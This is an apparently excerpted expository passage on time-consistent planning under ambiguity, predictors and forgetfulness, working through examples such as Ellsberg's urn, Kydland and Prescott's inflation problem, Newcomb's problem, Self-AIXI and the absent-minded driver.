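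Without rectangularity, working backwards can give the wrong answer. Suppose a parcel is equally likely to have to go north or south, and a courier will learn which tomorrow. A van has a 40% chance of arriving on time in either direction. A drone depends on the wind, which helps it one way and hinders it the other. Its chance is θ going north and 1 − θ going south, and the courier knows only that θ is between 0.2 and 0.8. A plan to use the drone whichever way the parcel has to go has a 50% chance of success for any θ. But once the courier learns that the parcel has to go north, the drone's worst case is 20%, compared with 40% for the van, so the courier takes the van.

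If the courier works backwards, he marks "van" in both directions and expects 40%. This would be correct if the wind could hinder the drone both ways, but it can't. He has to compare whole policies to find the better one, and then keep to it to benefit.

A common set of models contains every model within a fixed total distance of a reference model. Epstein and Schneider point out that such sets are not rectangular either, because a model that departs far from the reference on one branch can depart less on another. The planner can make the set rectangular by limiting the distance separately at each step. The economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent instead find the best plan and its worst-case model. At each later point, they then allow only models whose remaining distance from the reference is no greater than that of the worst-case model. The set of models the planner considers later therefore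 depends on its plan.

### Letting the plan shape the update

In *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, Hanany and Klibanoff (2007) develop a general theory in which updating depends on the agent's plan. They don't change the initial set of distributions, so the agent keeps Ellsberg's preferences. When news arrives, the agent applies Bayes' rule to only some of the distributions, chosen so that its plan remains optimal.

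In the two-stage urn where green wins, the agent planned to choose blue. After learning that the ball is not green, it keeps only the distributions under which blue is at least as probable as red. The worst case is then 1/2 for blue and 1/3 for red, so the agent chooses blue as planned. In the version where green does not win, the agent planned to choose red, so it keeps only the distributions under which red is at least as probable as blue. Hanany and Klibanoff show that the agent can always select distributions that preserve its plan, provided that no distribution in the set assigns zero probability to the news. They also identify the rule that discards as little of the set as possible.

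Treating red and blue as equally probable in both cases doesn't always remove this dependence on the plan. Suppose the agent can also take a bet that pays 0.6 whether the ball is red or blue, with the same payment on green as before. Adding this bet doesn't change either plan at the start. After the news, however, the agent will choose red only if it thinks the chance of red is at least 60%, and blue only if it thinks the chance of blue is at least 60%, so no single belief supports both plans.

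As a result, two agents with the same initial beliefs, the same news and the same remaining choice can bet on different colours because one of them would have won on green. This violates consequentialism, since a win on green is no longer possible.

The consistency that the agent gains can also be fragile. Suppose it has three bets, all of which pay 1 on green.

| Payment on red | Payment on blue | Worst case at the start | Value after "not green" |
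|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | **4/3** | 1 + r |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 7/6 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 3r |

Here $r$ is the lowest chance of red in the updated set. The first bet is strictly best at the start. It remains at least as good as the second only if $r$ is 1/2 or more, and at least as good as the third only if $r$ is 1/2 or less. So $r$ must be exactly 1/2, and all three bets are then worth 1.5. The agent can still follow its plan but no longer has a reason to prefer it. Hanany and Klibanoff use an example of this kind to prove that if the agent still applies the maximin rule to a set of distributions after the news, no update rule always keeps a strictly better plan strictly better.

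### Kosoy's update rule

The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy avoids this problem by letting the agent remember more than a set of distributions. Her agent also judges a policy by its worst case over a set of hypotheses. After a history $h$, it keeps every hypothesis $e$ that it had and attaches two numbers to it: the probability that $h$ would occur, and the expected utility that the agent's policy would have brought in the cases where $h$ did not occur. It then chooses the continuation with the highest value of

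$$\min_{e} \Bigl[ P_e(h)\, E_e[u \mid h] \;+\; P_e(\text{not } h)\, E_e[u \mid \text{not } h] \Bigr]$$

In the urn with $b$ blue balls, the ball is not green with probability (30 + b)/90. The prize on green contributes (60 − b)/90 to the value of either choice, even after the agent has learned that the ball is not green. Choosing blue is therefore worth b/90 + (60 − b)/90 = 2/3 for every $b$. Choosing red is worth 30/90 + (60 − b)/90, which falls to 1/3 when $b$ is 60, so the agent chooses blue, as planned. If green does not win, that contribution is zero. Blue is then worth b/90, which falls to 0 when $b$ is 0, and red is worth 1/3 for every $b$, so the agent chooses red.

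Consistency is almost automatic, because the expression in brackets is the policy's initial expected utility under $e$. The news leaves all rankings unchanged, including the strict ones. In the example with three bets, the values are still 4/3, 7/6 and 1. Hanany and Klibanoff's impossibility result does not apply, because Kosoy's agent still counts what it would have gained on branches that did not occur.

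Kosoy's agent therefore gives up consequentialism even more explicitly than Hanany and Klibanoff's. It also needs to know what it would have done at other histories, but not what it will do after $h$, which affects neither of the two numbers.

### Expecting to switch

An agent can also keep its original set, update every distribution by Bayes' rule, and accept that it will change its mind. *Dynamic choice under ambiguity* (Siniscalchi, 2011) studies a *sophisticated* agent of this kind, which foresees its later choices and plans around them.

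In his version of the urn, green again pays 1. Before the news, the agent can either take a safe bet that pays 1/2 if the ball is red or blue, or wait for the news and then choose between red and blue for a prize of 1. The safe bet has a worst case of 1/2. Waiting and choosing blue would be worth 2/3, but the agent knows that it will choose red, which makes waiting worth only 1/3, so it takes the safe bet. A naive agent would wait, planning to choose blue, and then choose red.

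Without the safe bet, the sophisticated agent would prefer not to learn whether the ball is green before choosing a colour. If it chose without knowing, it would choose blue and have a worst case of 2/3, compared with 1/3 if it chose after learning. It would therefore give up a payoff of up to 1/3 to avoid learning this first.

Another of Siniscalchi's examples shows how badly an agent can use good information. The agent wins 100 dollars if it correctly guesses whether a hidden coin shows heads or tails. Before guessing, it sees a signal that is correct 98% of the time under every distribution in its set. A false signal of heads and a false signal of tails each have probability 1%. The remaining 98% can be split in any proportion between correct signals of heads and correct signals of tails.

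At the start, following the signal is worth 98 dollars. Always guessing heads has a worst case of 1 dollar, because correct signals of "heads" might never occur. But when the signal is "heads", it must be false in that same worst case, so guessing heads has a worst case of 0. Guessing tails has a worst case of about 1 dollar, so the agent guesses tails. By the same reasoning, it guesses heads when the signal is "tails". Always guessing the opposite of the signal is worth 2 dollars at the start. The signal therefore adds 97 dollars to the value of guessing without it if the agent can commit to a plan, but only 1 dollar if it can't.

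Siniscalchi also shows how to detect sophistication from choices made at the start. If an agent would pay to remove red from its later options but is indifferent about removing blue, it evidently expects to choose red and wishes it would choose blue.

### Are the costs acceptable?

Each approach has a drawback. Rectangular sets remove Ellsberg's preference, plan-dependent updating makes the agent care about branches that did not occur, and sophisticated planning can make it avoid free information. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, use such results to argue against treating Ellsberg's choices as rational. They argue that this treatment leads to behavior most economists would consider absurd, such as sensitivity to irrelevant sunk costs and aversion to information. They also object that the sets of distributions are not beliefs in any familiar sense, because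 there is no useful way to update them.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein explain Ellsberg's choices as a good habit applied where it doesn't help. In ordinary life, the person who offers a bet can often influence the odds. If he could fill the urn after hearing your choice, a bet on blue would never win, so betting on red would be sensible. People may apply the same caution in an experiment where nobody can change the urn.

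Siniscalchi's *Two out of three ain't bad* replies that the apparently unreasonable behavior results from trade-offs that arise naturally under ambiguity. The news about green is informative, but it also gives the agent an opportunity to depart from its plan. This explains why a sophisticated agent would refuse the news. The reply is less convincing as a defence of how the agent updates, because Kosoy's agent faces the same urn and never has to refuse information, though it has to count gains it can no longer receive.

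In *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, Nehring (2009) agrees with Al-Najjar and Weinstein that the existing theories do not make Ellsberg's choices rational. He proposes that a rational agent should aim for robust choices instead of avoiding ambiguity. What counts as robust depends on the context, so he considers some violations of the usual consistency conditions legitimate.

*Dynamic Decision Making under Ambiguity* reports an experiment in which Bayesian updating was rejected for more than half of the participants. It also classifies people who depart from expected utility as naive, sophisticated or *resolute*. Resolute people keep to their first plan even though they would now choose otherwise. These results are evidence about how people behave, but they don't establish whether that behavior is a mistake.

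### Missing probability

In some cases, an agent can plan for the worst case without any of these problems. Wyeth and Hutter describe one such case for AIXI, an ideal learning agent that averages over programs that might be producing its observations. Some of these programs stop making predictions, and no algorithm can identify them all. The probabilities of the possible next observations can therefore add up to less than 1.

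One interpretation is that the missing probability is the chance that the agent will die. Wyeth and Hutter suggest that it could instead represent ignorance. The agent then has a set of distributions, which share out the missing probability among the possible continuations in every possible way. For utilities that are never negative, its worst-case value is a *Choquet integral*,

$$\int_0^{\infty} \nu(u \ge x)\, dx$$

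where $\nu(u \ge x)$ is the probability that the agent's belief definitely assigns to a utility of at least $x$.

Suppose the householder, who does not discount, gives a dry Saturday a probability of 50% and a wet one 30%, and leaves the other 20% unassigned. If she buys paint and uses it only in dry weather, the assigned part is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 6.8. The unassigned part goes to the worst weekend in the tree, painting in the rain, which is worth 2. This adds 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, for a total of 7.2. The set of distributions includes this weekend even if she does not plan to paint in the rain, so the 0.4 is the same for every plan.

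The missing probability always goes to the worst continuation of the history at which it went missing, whatever the agent plans to do next. The rest of the value is a weighted sum with a separate term for each branch. The agent can therefore improve each branch separately, as the proof requires, and it keeps to its plan. In Ellsberg's urn, by contrast, the worst distribution depends on the agent's plan, so a change on one branch can affect how the agent evaluates another.

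On a dry morning, the householder can restrict her initial belief to the histories that begin with what she has observed. Painting is then worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 and resting is worth 0.5 × 6 = 3. Bayes' rule would divide both numbers by 0.5, which doesn't change their order. Skipping the division makes approximation easier, because a program can often approximate the initial belief from below but not the updated one. Kosoy's agent likewise keeps the probability of reaching its present history. It also needs its second number, what it would have gained elsewhere, because this differs between hypotheses, whereas for the householder it is a single constant.

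If rewards are never negative and can be zero, the two interpretations of missing probability give the same value for a discounted sum of rewards, because the worst continuation gives zero reward from then on, as death would. Otherwise they can lead to different choices. In the earlier example, an agent chose at each step between a safe reward of 1 and a risky reward of 2, with an even chance that the risk would end everything. If missing probability means death, always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3, so the agent plays safe. If it means ignorance, the worst continuation still gives 1 at every step, because no smaller reward is possible. Since the weights halve at each step, the value of always taking the risk then satisfies $v = \tfrac12 \times 1 + \tfrac12(1 + v/2)$, which gives 4/3, so the agent takes the risk. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument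 that missing probability tends to coincide with a chance of death, but they also say that ignorance does not in itself justify planning for the worst.

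## When plans are predicted or forgotten

The householder could not plan one branch at a time when her neighbour would help on dry mornings only if she would also paint in the rain. A government has the same difficulty when people act on what they expect it to do later. Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that a government that always takes the best action in its current situation can do worse than one that follows a rule. This can happen even if everyone agrees on the government's goals and the government knows exactly what its actions will do.

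### A promise of stable prices

In Kydland and Prescott's main example, unemployment falls below its usual level only when inflation is higher than people expected. They drew the government's preferences as curves, but a simple formula shows the same problem. Suppose the government wants to minimise the cost

$$L = \tfrac12 p^2 + \tfrac12 (p - e - 2)^2$$

where $p$ is inflation and $e$ is the inflation that the public expects. The first term is the cost of inflation. The second is the cost of unemployment, which is zero when inflation exceeds expectations by two points.

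| Case | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public believes a promise of zero, and the government keeps it | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| The public believes the promise, and the government breaks it | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The public foresees what the government will do | 2 | 2 | 4 |

If the public believes a promise of zero inflation, keeping the promise gives the government a loss of 2. Inflation of 1 would reduce the loss to 1, so the government breaks its promise. The public can predict this. For any expected inflation $e$, the government's best choice is $(e+2)/2$, so it would choose 1.5 if the public expected 1, and 1.75 if the public expected 1.5. Its choice matches the expectation only when the public expects 2. The loss is then 4, and unemployment is no lower than it would have been with stable prices.

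The government's values never change, since it uses the same formula before and after the promise. The problem is its action tree, which takes the public's expectation as given and marks the best response to it. But whether the public expects zero depends partly on what the government would do if the public expected zero.

A small increase in inflation changes the cost at a rate of $p + (p - e - 2)$ if expectations stay fixed. If the public foresees the increase, expectations also rise, which changes the cost at a rate of $-(p - e - 2)$. A government that chooses after expectations have formed considers only the first effect. When actual and expected inflation are both zero, this effect is −2, so a little inflation would lower the cost. The two effects add up to $p$, so a government that considers both chooses zero inflation. Kydland and Prescott show more generally that, with two periods,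 choosing step by step gives the best policy only if the later policy doesn't affect people's earlier decisions, or if that effect makes no difference to the goal.

The problem can arise even when the public predicts imperfectly. Suppose expected inflation is always half of actual inflation. A government that chooses step by step then ends up with inflation of 4/3 and a loss of about 1.78, whereas a rule fixing inflation at 0.8 would give a loss of 1.6.

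Kydland and Prescott also give two examples that need no formula. Suppose it would be best if nobody built houses on a certain flood plain, but once houses are there, it is worth building dams to protect them. People who know this will build the houses, and the government will then build the dams. Similarly, once an invention exists, the most efficient policy is to give it no patent protection, but inventors who expect this have less reason to invent. Kydland and Prescott point out that few people would take this argument against patents seriously, and consider the same reasoning equally absurd when governments apply it to inflation.

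A government may not know how the public forms its expectations, but it can estimate this from past behavior, choose the best policy, and estimate again when the public adapts. In most of the examples Kydland and Prescott tried, this process settled on the consistent but inferior policy. In some, it never settled, and the government's attempts to stabilise the economy made it less stable.

Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, explains that the result was surprising because the problem arises even if all households are identical. Complaints about government are easy to understand if the ruler is a greedy despot or citizens have conflicting goals.

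Kydland and Prescott conclude that control theory cannot apply to economic planning if expectations are rational. Their argument rules out methods that choose the best action at each point in turn, but not methods that compare whole rules, which they recommend. In the example, if the government knows the public will expect whatever rate it adopts, a constant rate of $p$ gives a loss of $p^2/2 + 2$, so the government chooses zero.

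### Newcomb's problem

A single agent is in a similar position if someone can predict its choices. In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, an agent can take either a closed box alone or both that box and an open one containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise.

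An agent that follows *causal decision theory* considers only what its action would cause. Its action can't change what is in the closed box, and taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whatever that is, so it takes both. An agent that follows *evidential decision theory* also treats its action as evidence about things the action can't affect. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, this agent expects $990,000 from taking only the closed box and $11,000 from taking both. It would take only the closed box even if the predictor were right just 51% of the time.

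The causal agent is time-inconsistent in the same way as the government. If it could choose a policy before the prediction, and the predictor responded to that policy, it would plan to take only the closed box. Once the predictor has filled the boxes, it prefers to take both.

Everitt and colleagues add to the problem a contract that the agent can sign before the prediction. Signing costs 300,000 dollars, and the agent must pay another 2,000 if it takes both boxes. The causal agent signs because the contract will make it take only the closed box. The predictor foresees this, so the agent ends up with 700,000 dollars. The evidential agent refuses because it would take only the closed box anyway.

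In their calculation, the causal agent values refusing the contract at $501,000 because it thinks the closed box is as likely to be full as empty. If it knew that it would take both boxes and that the predictor would probably foresee this, it would expect only $11,000 from refusing and should be willing to pay up to $989,000 to sign.

### How much of a plan counts as evidence

An agent that acts more than once can treat its next action as evidence, or its whole plan. Everitt and colleagues therefore define two evidential theories for sequences of decisions. In all their theories, the value of taking action $a$ at history $h$ and then following a policy π has the form

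$$V^{\pi}(ha) = \sum_o P(o)\,\bigl[u(o) + V^{\pi}(hao)\bigr]$$

where $u(o)$ is the utility of the next observation $o$. The theories differ in the probability $P(o)$.

- An *action-evidential* agent uses the probability of $o$ given the history and the action it is about to take.
- A *policy-evidential* agent uses the probability of $o$ given the history, the next action and all the later actions in its policy.
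- A causal agent uses the probability of $o$ if something outside the system set the action to $a$, so the action reveals nothing about its causes.

There is only one causal form. An agent could also imagine setting all its later actions from outside, but this would give it no further evidence about the present. The next observation would therefore have the same probability, as Everitt and colleagues prove.

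A story about a parasite shows how the theories differ. The parasite makes people more likely to pet cats and later makes them ill. Half of all agents have it. An agent can first see a doctor, which loses it 4 points and prevents the illness. Among agents that don't see the doctor, all the healthy ones meet a kitten, but only 20% of the infected ones do. An agent gains 1 point for petting the kitten and loses 10 if it becomes ill. Infected agents pet the kitten 80% of the time and healthy ones 20% of the time.

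Both evidential agents would leave the kitten alone, because petting it would be evidence of infection. The causal agent would pet it, since petting doesn't cause the infection. They value skipping the doctor as follows.

| Agent | Plan if it meets a kitten | Value of skipping the doctor | Value of seeing the doctor | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action-evidential | Leave it alone | −4.3 | −4 | See the doctor |
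| Policy-evidential | Leave it alone | −3.5 | −4 | Skip the doctor |
| Causal | Pet it | −4.4 | −4 | See the doctor |

At first, the action-evidential agent gives infection a probability of 50%, because it will count leaving the kitten alone as evidence against infection only when it does so. The policy-evidential agent already counts its plan to leave the kitten alone as evidence, which lowers its probability of infection to 11/31, or about 35%, so the doctor seems too expensive.

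The policy-evidential result depends on an odd detail of the model. An infected agent that meets no kitten still takes a second action, which has no effect but matches the policy only half the time. The agent assumes only that the actions it actually takes will match its policy, and learns nothing from what it would have done with a kitten it never met. The second action therefore makes infection look less likely. Without it, the probability of infection given the policy would be 21/41, or about 51%. Skipping the doctor would then be worth −5.1, and the policy-evidential agent would go to the doctor too.

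If plans count as evidence, an agent might try to make rain less likely by planning to do something very improbable if it rains. Everitt and colleagues exclude most such plans by requiring policies to be time-consistent. If it did rain, another action would usually be better, so the agent can't adopt the plan.

The same requirement makes evidential agents avoid information. In another version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can look into the closed box before choosing. The table gives the dollar value of four policies when the predictor is right 99% of the time.

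| Policy | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look, then take only the closed box | 500,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Look, then take both | 501,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |
| Don't look; take only the closed box | 990,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Don't look; take both | 11,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |

At the start, the policy-evidential agent would be just as happy to look and then take only the closed box as not to look. But once it has seen what is in the box, its choice is no longer evidence about the contents, so it prefers to take both boxes. It foresees this, so it doesn't look. It would pay up to 979,000 dollars to avoid looking, and the action-evidential agent would pay up to 489,000. The causal agent doesn't care whether it looks, since it takes both boxes either way.

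Everitt and colleagues judge a theory by how much utility its followers get. They accept neither causal nor evidential decision theory as final, because the causal agent does badly in Newcomb's problem and the evidential agents do badly with the parasite. The causal agent's choice also depends on whether the modeller treats each uncertainty as a hidden fact that already exists or as a chance event still to come. If the model has only one possible hidden state, the causal and action-evidential agents behave identically. Everitt and colleagues know of no general principle for deciding how to classify each uncertainty.

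Evidential reasoning doesn't prevent inconsistency in the thought experiment called *counterfactual mugging*. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for 100 dollars. If it lands heads, the predictor gives the agent 10,000 dollars, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth ½ × 10,000 − ½ × 100 = 4,950 dollars, and one of refusing is worth nothing.

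Once the agent knows the coin has landed tails, paying costs it 100 dollars. Paying can't bring it the 10,000 dollars and isn't evidence that it will receive them, so a causal agent and both kinds of evidential agent would refuse. As in the case of the helpful neighbour, an instruction for one branch changes the payoff on another, and the agent loses its reason to follow the instruction when it learns which branch it is on.

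### Agents that predict their own actions

Most planning agents assume that they will choose well later. An agent could instead predict its later actions from its past behavior. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya et al., 2023) studies such an agent, Self-AIXI, which is a variant of the ideal learning agent AIXI. Self-AIXI has one set of hypotheses about its environment and another about its own policy, and it updates both by Bayes' rule. At each step it takes the action that would be best if it then behaved as it predicts, so it never searches through later decisions.

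Self-AIXI improves by updating its predictions of its own actions. When it chooses a slightly better action than it had predicted, it learns to expect better actions, and it can then improve on those. Catt and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, its expected performance approaches AIXI's. In experiments with practical approximations of both agents, the approximation of Self-AIXI did better in three environments and equally well in two.

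One of the conditions limits how much worse the agent would do after actions it avoids than after actions it takes. To see why this matters, suppose the householder doesn't discount and gives herself only a 20% chance of painting on a dry morning if she has paint. Buying paint is then worth 0.6 × (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 6) + 0.4 × 6, or about 6.5, so she goes to the cinema for 7. If she had bought the paint, she would have used it on a dry morning, because 10 is more than 6. But if she never buys paint, she may never discover this. Catt and colleagues conjecture that the condition holds for Self-AIXI except in exotic cases.

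Self-AIXI treats its own policy and its environment as independent, so its choice of action gives it no evidence about the rest of the world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser et al., 2025) drops this assumption. Its agents' hypotheses describe whole "universes", each containing both the agent and everything around it. An agent can therefore treat its own choices as evidence about other agents that are likely to reason as it does.

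The standard example is a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of the same agent. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. A causal agent defects, since defecting gets it more whatever its copy does. An evidential agent that assigns probability $q$ to its copy making the same choice values cooperating at $3q$ and defecting at $q + 5(1-q)$, so it cooperates if $q$ is above 5/7.

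Meulemans and colleagues' agents can suspect that they are similar to each other without being told. An agent that starts with a preference for simple hypotheses will tend to suspect this because a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two different agents. If the true universe is among the hypotheses, the agents eventually settle into what Meulemans and colleagues call a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is nearly the best available by its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its behavior is linked to that of others. This equilibrium does not guarantee cooperation, because an agent may never test its beliefs about actions it doesn't take.

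These agents also have to decide which of their own future actions to treat as evidence. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) examines "joint AIXI", which predicts actions and observations as a single sequence. It is an action-evidential agent, because its next action changes the weights of its hypotheses but the actions it intends to take later do not. Wyeth and Hutter call this "somewhat short-sighted".

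Joint AIXI can also fail to learn a simple environment that repeats each action back to the agent as a reward. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some sequences of actions, the agent never settles on the right prediction. A standard adjustment that makes its probabilities add up to 1 solves this problem in every deterministic environment that a computer could simulate. It is unclear how much the failure matters, since an adversary would have to choose the actions, and joint AIXI might never choose them itself.

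### The absent-minded driver

An agent that forgets may be unable to improve its branches separately because it can't tell them apart. Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997) illustrates this with a man in a bar planning his drive home. The second motorway exit leads home, which is worth 4 to him. The first leads to a dangerous area, worth 0. If he passes both, he spends the night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and when he reaches one, he won't remember whether he has already passed another.

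If he must do the same thing at every exit, his best plan is to continue, which is worth 1. He can do better by choosing at random. If he continues with probability $p$ at each exit, the plan is worth

$$p^2 + 4p(1-p) = 4p - 3p^2$$

The expected payoff is highest at $p = 2/3$, where it equals 4/3. Randomising can help only an agent that may reach the same decision twice without knowing it, because with any other kind of forgetfulness some fixed plan is at least as good as any random one.

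The driver may want to change his plan once he is on the road. Suppose first that he can't randomise and has planned to continue. When he sees an exit, he thinks it is equally likely to be the first or the second, so leaving is worth ½ × 4 = 2, more than the 1 he gets by continuing. Yet his tastes haven't changed, and he has learned nothing, since he knew in the bar that he would come to an exit. If he reasons that he would also have left at the first exit, he concludes that he must be at the first exit and should continue after all.

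The problem remains if he can randomise. With $p = 2/3$, he passes two second exits for every three first exits, so he gives the first exit a probability of 3/5. Piccione and Rubinstein then let him choose a new probability for this exit and any later one. Its value is

$$\tfrac35\,(4p - 3p^2) + \tfrac25\,(4 - 3p)$$

This is 1.6 for his original plan but reaches 1.8 at $p = 1/3$, so he wants to leave more often than he had planned. The only plan he would not want to change in this way is to continue with probability 4/9, which is worth only 1.19 when evaluated from the bar.

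### What the driver can control

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, reply that there is no paradox or inconsistency. The driver can choose only what he does at the exit in front of him, so he should treat his behavior at the other exit as fixed and assume he continues there with probability 2/3.

If he leaves now, he gets 4 if this is the second exit and nothing if it is the first, so leaving is worth 2/5 × 4 = 8/5. If he continues and this is the first exit, he reaches the second, where he gets 4 with probability 1/3 and 1 with probability 2/3, for an average of 2. If he continues and this is the second exit, he gets 1. Continuing is therefore worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5. Because the two choices are worth the same, he has no reason to depart from his plan. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that the best plan always passes this test.

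He values his situation at 8/5 on the road, though the same plan was worth 4/3 in the bar, because on the road he counts exits instead of trips. In nine typical trips, he leaves at the first exit three times, gets home twice and ends up at the motel four times. His total payoff is 2 × 4 + 4 × 1 = 12, or 4/3 per trip. On these trips he reaches the first exit nine times and the second exit six times, for 15 exits in all. The six trips that reach the second exit each count twice, so the total over all exits is 24, or 8/5 per exit.

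The same counting explains why $p = 1/3$ looked attractive. The calculation assumes that he reaches six second exits, as under his old plan, and then follows the new one. If he used the new probability at every exit, he would reach only three second exits in nine trips, and his average would fall from 4/3 to 1.

A forgetful traveller's expectations about where he will end up can also change without any news. *The Forgetful Passenger* (Aumann, Hart and Perry, 1997) considers a passenger in a car that continues with probability 1/2 at each of two exits. Before the trip, he gives the end of the road a probability of 1/4. When the car comes to an exit, he thinks it is the first with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 1/3. His probability of reaching the end therefore rises to 2/3 × 1/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, although he knew all along that the car would come to an exit.

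The tie at 8/5 depends on the driver assigning probability 3/5 to being at the first exit. Piccione and Rubinstein consider another rule, which divides the probability of each trip equally among the exits the driver reaches on it. This rule raises the probability of being at the first exit to 2/3, so continuing is worth 5/3 and leaving is worth 4/3, and the driver no longer wants to follow the best plan.

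They show that this rule can cost an agent money. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a driver takes a road with one exit or a road with two. The exits all look alike, and he always continues. Under this rule, he thinks at every exit that he is equally likely to be on either road, so he will accept a bet that wins 1.10 dollars on the one-exit road and loses 1 dollar on the other. If someone offers him the bet at every exit, he wins 1.10 dollars on half of his trips and loses 2 dollars on the other half.

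In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, a reply to their critics, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) accept that Aumann and colleagues' assumption is plausible, but not that it is the only reasonable one. The driver may face the same decision again in identical circumstances, so they ask why he shouldn't treat a change of mind now as evidence of what he will do next time. They also think the paradox is strongest when the driver can't randomise, a case in which Aumann and colleagues' reply doesn't help. If he plans to continue, he will want to leave when he reaches an exit, for an expected payoff of 2 instead of 1. If he plans to leave, any exit he sees must be the first, so he will want to continue and leave at the next one.

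Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, attributes the paradox to how the problem is set up. He argues that a model should never treat two successive decisions on the same path as one. The driver then becomes two agents, who are equally likely to reach the first exit and don't know which of them did. If both behave the same way, each continues with probability 2/3. But Piccione and Rubinstein point out that this game has another solution, in which one agent always leaves and the other always continues. Its average payoff is 2, which the driver can't achieve because he can't tell his two selves apart.

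Treating each choice separately can also leave an agent with a bad plan. Suppose an agent chooses left or right, forgets its choice, and chooses again. It gets 2 for choosing right twice, 1 for choosing left twice, and nothing otherwise. If it plans to choose left twice, changing either choice alone would leave it with nothing, so it has no reason to abandon the worse plan.

In a 2009 post also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Wei Dai asks why the driver shouldn't just follow the best plan, either remembered from the bar or worked out again at each exit. He would then have the right probability without needing to estimate which exit he has reached. A commenter tried to find the best probability by maximising the driver's average per exit and got about 0.53. Judged from the bar, that plan is worth only 1.28, because the calculation counts longer trips twice.

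### Forgetting a fact

Forgetting can disrupt a plan even if the agent never confuses two decisions on the same path. Piccione and Rubinstein give an example in which the agent learns something, acts on it, and then forgets it before acting again. Suppose an agent sees a fair coin land. If it stops, it gets 2 points after heads or 1 point after tails. If it goes on, it will forget how the coin landed and then have to guess, with 3 points for a correct guess. Its best plan is to stop after heads, go on after tails, and guess "tails", which earns 2.5 points on average.

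If the coin lands heads, the agent would rather go on and guess "heads", for 3 points instead of 2. Whether it can depends on what it can pass on to its later self. If it can change only its present action, it will still guess "tails" later and get nothing, so it should stop as planned. If it can remember a decision but not the fact behind it, it can decide now to guess "heads" later. Piccione and Rubinstein compare this to an officer in the field who can't describe the enemy's position to the artillery but can still tell them whether to fire.

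## What an agent can do if it expects to change its mind

On Monday an agent can plan what it will do on Tuesday, but it usually has to choose again when Tuesday comes, and by then it may prefer something else. Lattimore and Hutter give an example, set here over three days. On Monday, the agent can stop and receive 4 points, or go on and receive 1. If it goes on, it can take 3 points on Tuesday and finish, or take 1 point on Tuesday and 3 on Wednesday. On Monday, it multiplies the points for the three days by weights of 2, 1 and 2. On Tuesday, it multiplies Tuesday's points by 3 and Wednesday's by 1.

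| Course of action | Rewards | Value on Monday | Value on Tuesday | Agent that follows it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go on, then take 3 on Tuesday | 1, 3, 0 | 5 | **9** | Naive |
| Stop on Monday | 4, 0, 0 | 8 | 0 | Sophisticated |
| Go on, then wait for Wednesday | 1, 1, 3 | **9** | 6 | Resolute |

Tuesday's values leave out Monday's reward, which the agent already has.

A *naive* agent goes on because it expects to wait for Wednesday, which is worth 9. On Tuesday it takes the 3 points, so by Monday's weights it ends up with 5. A *sophisticated* agent knows that it would take the 3 points, so it compares 8 for stopping with 5 for going on, and stops. A *resolute* agent goes on and then waits, although on Tuesday it would rather take the 3 points.

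More exactly, an agent at history $h_{<t}$ chooses as follows:

- A resolute agent takes the first action of a policy that maximises $V_{d^1}(h_{<t})$, the value by its original weights.
- A naive agent takes the first action of a policy that maximises $V_{d^t}(h_{<t})$, the value by its present weights.
- A sophisticated agent takes an action $a$ that maximises $V^{\pi}_{d^t}(h_{<t}\,a)$, where π is the policy it will actually follow afterwards.

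Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give matching definitions for weights that depend on distance. They prove that resolute, naive and sophisticated policies all exist in any task that must end within a fixed number of steps. A naive or sophisticated agent of this sort can decide from its present situation alone. A resolute agent may also need to know how much time has passed, because it still judges by the weights it held at the start.

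### A game between successive selves

Strotz called sophisticated conduct "consistent planning", and described the consumer's task as finding "the best plan among those that he will actually follow". We can treat this as a game in which each date has its own player, who chooses one action and judges the result by that date's weights. A sophisticated policy is then a subgame-perfect policy. If the game has a last step, the agent can find such a policy by working backwards, as in an ordinary action tree, but it has to choose each action by the weights of the date when that action is taken.

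Hu and Zhou simulate a gambler who repeatedly revises his plan to fit his actual behavior. They prove that if there are T periods, he reaches the same result within T − 1 rounds of revision, because each round corrects at least one more step, counting from the end.

Strotz thought that a consistent planner would behave as if he discounted at a constant rate, equal to the rate at which his true weights fall at the present moment. Robert Pollak corrected this solution in 1968. He also found that naive and sophisticated consumers spend identically if their utility is the logarithm of what they consume. Suppose a consumer with today-first weights has 12 units to use over three days. If he is naive, he plans to use 6, 3 and 3. On the second day he counts the third day half as much as the second, so he divides the remaining 6 units into 4 and 2. If he is sophisticated, he foresees this division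 but still uses 6 units on the first day. Because he will divide his savings badly, saving is less effective, but he also has more reason to save, and with logarithmic utility the two effects cancel.

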